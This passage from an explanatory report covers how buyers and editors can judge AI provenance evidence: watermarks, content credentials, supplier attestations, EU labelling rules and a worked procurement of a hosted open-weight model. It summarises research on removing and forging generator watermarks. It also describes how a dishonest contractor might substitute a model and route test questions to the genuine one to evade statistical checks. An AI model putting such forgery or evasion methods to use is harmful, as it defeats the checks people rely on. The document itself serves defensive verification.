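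Someone could also use an untampered camera to photograph a fake picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images. A staged scene with real actors would presumably pass the check.

### Watermarks from the generator

Credentials are often lost by accident. Social networks resize and compress pictures, which can strip out the record. C2PA therefore also allows a *soft binding*, which is a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's visible features that leads back to a stored copy of the record. The resized picture no longer matches the digest in that copy, so someone has to judge whether it is the same picture as the original. C2PA recommends this manual review for matches found by fingerprint.

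AI companies can also use watermarks on their own, to mark their generators' output. One common kind hides a fixed string of bits in the picture, and a detector counts how many bits match. In an unmarked picture, each bit has about an even chance of matching. If the string has 20 bits and the detector requires at least 18 matches, the chance of a false alarm is

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 1 in 5,000

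because there are 190 ways to get exactly 18 matches, 20 ways to get 19 and one way to get all 20. The designer can lower the rate by requiring more matches, but the detector will then miss more marked pictures that someone has cropped or compressed.

A watermark detector looks for one maker's mark. If it finds nothing, the picture may still have come from another company's generator or from an open-weight model that adds no mark, or someone may have removed the mark. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) presents a method that can remove marks and copy them onto other pictures, though it sometimes blurs water, trees or clouds.

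A watermark detector's false-alarm rate covers accidental detections, not forgeries. *PP-Mark* (2026) tested two research watermark designs against copied marks, with each detector set to flag 1% of unmarked pictures. The detector for Tree-Ring accepted an average of 95.3% of the forgeries, and the detector for Gaussian Shading accepted all of them. If such a detector recognises 98% of genuine marks, it is 98 times as likely to flag a genuinely marked picture as an unmarked one, but only about as likely to flag a genuinely marked picture as a forgery of this kind. These results don't show how well commercial watermarks would resist copying.

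A forger may need only a single marked picture and a substitute for the original generator. *Reject and Report* (2026) describes attacks that use these to put the mark on a real photograph, which can make it look AI-generated. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) uses the term "reprompting attack" for a forgery that creates an entirely new picture with the copied mark. Someone could use this attack to blame a company for a harmful image that its generator never made.

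### Who would fake the label

People have different reasons to fake a "made by AI" label and a "captured by camera" label, so the two labels carry different weights under the same odds rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an editor looks at 1,000 AI-generated pictures and 1,000 photographs, labeled as follows.

| Label that passes the check | AI-generated pictures with it | Photographs with it | Evidential weight |
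|---|---|---|---|
| "Made by AI" | 500 | 1 | 500 in favour of AI |
| "Captured by camera" | 5 | 50 | 10 in favour of a photograph |

Hardly anyone gains by passing off a holiday photo as AI-generated, so false AI labels are rare here, but someone who fakes a news picture gains a lot from a camera label. If forgers put camera labels on 25 of the 1,000 AI-generated pictures, the label's weight would fall from 10 to 2. The editor should expect more false camera labels among dramatic pictures than among dull ones.

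If a real photograph could ruin someone, such as a politician shown taking a bribe, that person has a motive to want an AI watermark on it. If 100 of every 1,000 such photographs had a copied mark, the weight of the AI label would drop from 500 to 5. An AI label is therefore strong evidence for most pictures, but much weaker for one that a powerful person wants to discredit.

A missing label is weaker evidence. With the numbers in the table, a missing AI label roughly halves the odds that a picture is AI-generated. A missing camera label hardly changes those odds, because 950 of the 1,000 photographs don't have one either.

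Honest people may also have reasons to avoid credentials. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) discusses a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker wants to anonymously leak footage of corporate wrongdoing, but her editing software adds Content Credentials and asked for her name and email address when she installed it. She would be wise to make sure nothing in the file identifies her, even though the footage is real.

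### Labelling duties

The European Union now requires some AI labels. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the AI Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output so that software can detect it. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* says generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has now passed.

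Those who use the systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes and certain AI-written text on matters of public interest. According to Dastra, this duty had no grace period. Net Influencer reports that the European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way for companies to comply.

The generator's mark is still a statement by the generator's maker, and requiring it by law doesn't make it harder to copy. The law could make a missing mark more informative, though. If the share of AI-generated pictures with a mark rose from 50% to 90%, finding no mark would cut the odds that a picture is AI-generated to about a tenth of what they were before the check, instead of half. This would apply mainly to everyday pictures, because someone making a deepfake to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark, or try to remove it.

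An accurate label can also mislead. Anthropic began watermarking AI-generated text because of the EU rules. Masnick objects that a label meaning only "some AI was used" could group someone who wrote an article and had a model correct their English with someone who had the model invent the whole thing.

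## Deciding what evidence to accept from a supplier

EU law now requires AI companies to make a statement about their output by labeling it. Governments can also demand statements from their suppliers. For several years, the United States required software suppliers to attest to their own security practices on a standard form.

### The US government's attestation form

Under a policy dating from 2022, federal agencies could use most commercial software only after its producer had attested to developing it securely. GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024) is the form as issued by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. The company's chief executive signed it, or an employee with authority to bind the company. The signer attested that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company consistently:

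- built its software in secure environments, with multi-factor login, access logs and continuous monitoring
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy
- kept provenance records "to the greatest extent feasible"
- looked for vulnerabilities before each release and accepted reports of them

A signer who wilfully gave false information risked prosecution under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, a criminal law on false statements. Instead of signing, a company could submit a report from an approved outside assessor. An agency could still use software from a company that couldn't attest to every practice, provided the company named the missing practices, explained how it reduced the risk and supplied a plan for adopting them.

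The form covers how a company works, not what any particular file contains. It has spaces for a product's name and version but none for a digest, and a signed copy stayed in force for future versions until the company reported a change in its practices. A company with an intruder in its build pipeline could sign truthfully if it had followed every practice on the list.

The form also excluded freely available software and other companies' components. A contractor running a downloaded open-weight model on an open-source server would have attested only to its own code, which might be little more than a login page and a billing system.

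### From requirement to option

The requirement began with *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB gave agencies 270 days to collect statements for critical software and a year for the rest. It revised the policy in June 2023, and CISA released its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) in March 2024, after both original deadlines. One point of dispute was who had to sign. Federal News Network reported that a late draft allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, but the final version let the chief executive delegate the task.

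In January 2025, President Biden ordered a stricter system to provide "greater assurance" that suppliers were following the practices they attested to (Federal Register, 2025). Suppliers would have sent CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, both their statements and supporting evidence. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), CISA would have checked that the forms were complete, and the National Cyber Director would have published the results and could have referred failures to the Attorney General. President Trump removed these provisions less than five months later in *Executive Order 14306* (White House, 2025).

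The requirement ended on 23 January 2026, when OMB withdrew its earlier memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calling the process they had created "unproven and burdensome". Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) says that agencies may still use the form but no longer have to. Each agency now decides what evidence it needs.

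"Unproven" is a fair description, since a buyer who never checks the statements can't find out how many are false. The 2025 order would have begun to address this by requiring checks, but the government dropped that requirement and later dropped the form as well.

The new memorandum contains one useful suggestion for buyers of AI services. Agencies may require a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. For cloud platforms, OMB advises them to ask for one that covers the live production environment. The supplier still writes the list, but an auditor can compare it with the software that the servers' hardware has measured.

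### Liability without observation

Signed statements take little time to complete. The official estimate for the form was 3 hours and 20 minutes, excluding the work of adopting the practices. Outside checks are much more expensive, and buyers may abandon them for that reason. The US Defense Department had planned to require about 80,000 contractors, from November 2026, to hire an outside company to check their compliance with 110 security controls. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the department suspended the plan in July, arguing that the cost was driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department kept self-assessments and government inspections of selected contractors.

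A survey in 2025 had found that only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for the outside checks. This supports the complaint about cost, but it also casts doubt on the self-assessments, because the checks covered controls that such contracts already required. (A company can have the controls and still not be ready for an audit.)

The main argument for accepting a signed statement is that a supplier can lose money if it signs a false one. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover money from contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment, and a private citizen can sue on its behalf for a share of the recovery.

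The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* describes a company that in January 2021 scored its own security controls at 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that the score was actually −142. MORSECORP didn't correct it until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company, so the Defense Department's records showed the wrong score for more than two years.

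Two similar cases ended in autumn 2026. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports a $13 million settlement by the aerospace company ILC, whose parent company says it did not admit liability. All three cases involved whistleblowers, who each received about 18% of the money. ILC's whistleblower was its former director of cybersecurity. The cases concerned security requirements in defence contracts, not the software form, but they show that a buyer typically learns a supplier's statement is false only when someone inside the company knows and is willing to speak.

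Suppose the threat of liability stops three in four suppliers from signing a statement they know to be false. The signature then has an evidential weight of 4 against deliberate lies, but still only 1 against an intrusion the signer doesn't know about. A signed statement is worth requesting because it makes compensation easier to claim and may prompt someone to check the facts before signing, but the buyer learns almost nothing from it about a particular server.

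### How much a second check adds

A buyer who finds one check too weak can ask for a second, which adds most when it catches compromises the first misses.

Take the earlier illustrative odds of 49:1 that a system is sound. Suppose two checks, A and B, always pass a sound system, and each misses 10% of compromised ones. One pass has a weight of 10 and raises the odds to 490:1. The weight of two passes depends on

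**P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)**

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Compromises that pass both | Weight of two passes | Odds after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, because the checks are independent | 1% | 100 | 4,900:1 |
| Half | 5% | 20 | 980:1 |
| All | 10% | 10 | 490:1 |

In the bottom row, the buyer has paid for a second check and gained nothing. Two checks can also catch more than independent ones would, if each tends to catch what the other misses. A signature check can't detect that a key was stolen, so the best check to add to it is one that can, even if it is poor at everything else.

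A small shared weakness limits what any number of checks can achieve. Suppose each check misses 10% of compromises, including the same 2% in which a stolen key defeats every check the buyer uses, and the other misses are independent. Two passes then have a weight of about 38, and a third check of the same kind raises this only to about 49. More such checks couldn't raise it above 50, because the 2% would pass them all.

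Nobody publishes figures for how often checks fail together, so the buyer has to look for the causes.

| What checks may share | What to ask | Checks that could fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and accounts | Which key or login produced each piece of evidence, and who can use it? | A release signature and a provenance record from the same hijacked pipeline, as at TanStack |
| Staff | Who can approve a release, and who can change the expected values? | A quote and its reference value, if one administrator controls both the software and the published digest |
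| Build services | Where did each builder get its compiler and other tools? | Two rebuilds that start from the same infected tool |
| Hardware vendors | Whose chip signed each quote? | A processor's quote and a GPU check that relies on it |

To use the answers, the buyer can pick one key, person or company, assume it has been compromised, and cross out every check that depends on it. If no checks remain, all the evidence depends on that one key, person or company.

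### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a city's housing office wants to summarise letters from tenants, many of which contain medical and financial details. A contractor offers access to an open-weight model on protected servers rented from a large cloud company. In its bid, the contractor says it serves the model "as released" and includes a signed statement about its security practices.

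The office starts by splitting the offer into separate claims. It decides what evidence it needs for each one before it sees what the contractor has, so that a persuasive sales presentation can't lower the standard.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Who produces it | Who the office still has to trust | What should stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are the developer's release | A signed manifest covering every file | The developer | Whoever controls the developer's signing account | A digest doesn't match, or the signer is wrong |
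| The serving software matches its source code | A rebuild from named source code, and a review of that code | An auditor hired by the office | The auditor and the makers of the build tools | A difference that nobody can explain |
| The servers loaded these files | A fresh quote covering the software, the weights and the connection's key | The servers' processors | The chip makers | The quote omits the weights, or the contractor won't hand it over |
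| The contractor can't reach the hardware | A signed endorsement of each machine | The cloud company | The cloud company and its guards | The contractor signed the endorsement itself |
| The answers come from these weights | A statistical test on everyday requests, then re-computation of a random sample | The office and the auditor | The auditor | Repeated failures that the agreed settings don't explain |
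| The contractor doesn't keep the letters | The code review and the quote, plus a contractual promise for everything outside the protected machines | The auditor, the processors and the contractor | The contractor, outside the protected machines | The code sends letters elsewhere, or the contractor won't sign |
| The summaries are accurate enough | A test on old letters | The office's caseworkers | The people who chose the letters | A score below a minimum set in advance |

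The digests for the weights in the first quote don't match the developer's manifest. The contractor explains that it runs a 4-bit version to save memory. This needn't be fraud, but the claim that the model runs "as released" is false. The office could instead accept the claim that the contractor runs a particular conversion of the model. The auditor would then have to repeat the conversion and get the same digests, and the caseworkers would have to test the 4-bit version. In this example, the contractor agrees to run the original weights at a slightly higher price.

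The contractor also offers a web page with a green tick beside each server. The office asks for the quotes themselves and checks them on its own computer. It takes the expected digest of the weights from the developer's manifest and the expected digest of the software from the auditor's rebuild, so none of the expected values come from the contractor.

The odds rule gives a rough idea of whether these results are good enough to support the claim that the contractor serves the advertised model. The 2024 audit of model suppliers suggested prior odds of about 1.8:1. A pass on the audit's statistical test has a weight of about 4 against a quantized copy, so it raises the odds to between 7:1 and 8:1. If one in 20 dishonest contractors would forge a quote, a valid quote then raises the odds to about 150:1.

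That calculation treats the test and the quote as independent, which probably overstates the strength of the combined evidence. They share no key or vendor, but a contractor prepared to forge quotes would probably also learn to recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model. If every forger did this, the statistical test would not help detect them, and the odds would be only about 35:1.

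The office should accept the claim if

**odds that the claim is true > loss if it is false / gain if it is true**

If a secretly substituted model would do 20 times as much harm (for example, by leaving eviction dates out of summaries) as the genuine one would do good, odds of 35:1 are enough. If it would do 100 times as much harm, the office needs more evidence. Another statistical test is a poor choice because the same forger could pass it too. The cloud company's endorsement is better because a forger using a processor on its own premises couldn't easily get one. These numbers are rough, but the office can use them to decide where to spend its money.

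Few purchases justify all this work. If the office only wanted help drafting public leaflets, it could reasonably accept the contractor's signed statement and run its own tests of the model's writing.

### After acceptance

All this evidence describes the service at a particular time. The Defense Department's chief information officer made a similar criticism of its certification programme, which SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports she wants to make less focused on point-in-time assessments. The housing office might write a schedule like this into the contract:

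| Evidence | When to renew it |
|---|---|
| Quote | Every connection |
| Lists of revoked keys and withdrawn software | Every day |
| Re-computation of sampled answers | Every week |
| Source review and rebuild | Every new version of the serving software |
| Accuracy test | Every change to the weights, system prompt or settings |
| Endorsement of the machines | Every year, and whenever the contractor adds or replaces a server |
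| Contractor's signed statement | Every year, and within five days of learning that it is wrong |

The five-day limit is there because MORSECORP left its score uncorrected for 11 months after hearing from its consultant. Yearly renewal of endorsements replaces the five-year default in Intel's tool.

When a manufacturer revokes a key, the office's system should immediately stop sending letters to the affected server instead of adding a warning to a report. It should do the same if it can't download a current revocation list. The office also needs a record of which quote covered each batch of letters, so that if a key is found months later to have been stolen, it can work out whose letters the thief might have read. The office can't rely on the revocation date for this, because the theft may have happened much earlier.

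Updates are a more frequent problem. The office's verifier should keep a list of approved digests and refuse to send letters to a server running anything else. The contractor then has a good reason to announce each new version in advance and let the office test it. US agencies can now use a standard GSA contract clause for AI to help with this, which took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the clause gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the replacement and the chance to run its own tests. It recommends that private buyers copy this structure, which is sensible because notice alone doesn't help a customer who can't try the new model before the old one disappears.

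Agencies buying an open-weight model should also check whether the GSA clause allows it. In August, Will (2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected that an earlier draft might exclude open-source AI.

Security fixes may be too urgent to wait for a full review. The contract can let two people at the office approve an urgent update after a short comparison of the code, and require the auditor to finish the review within a week. The office should choose those two people itself, so that an intruder at the contractor can't use this faster route alone.

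Someone also has to watch for unannounced releases. The auditor can check new signatures in the developer's or the contractor's name in the public logs against the announced versions. An unexplained signature could mean that someone has stolen the signing account, even if the office never installs the release. Alerts should also cover a change of signer, a release from a failed build and the removal of an approval rule. They have to reach a person who can cut off the service even at night, since the attackers behind the malicious LiteLLM and TanStack releases needed only minutes or hours.

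Finally, the office should test its own verifier. Twice a year, it can run separate tests with a wrong digest, an expired endorsement and an old revocation list, and confirm that the verifier rejects each one. If the verifier has accepted every quote for a year, the contractor may be honest, or the verifier may have a bug that makes it accept anything.
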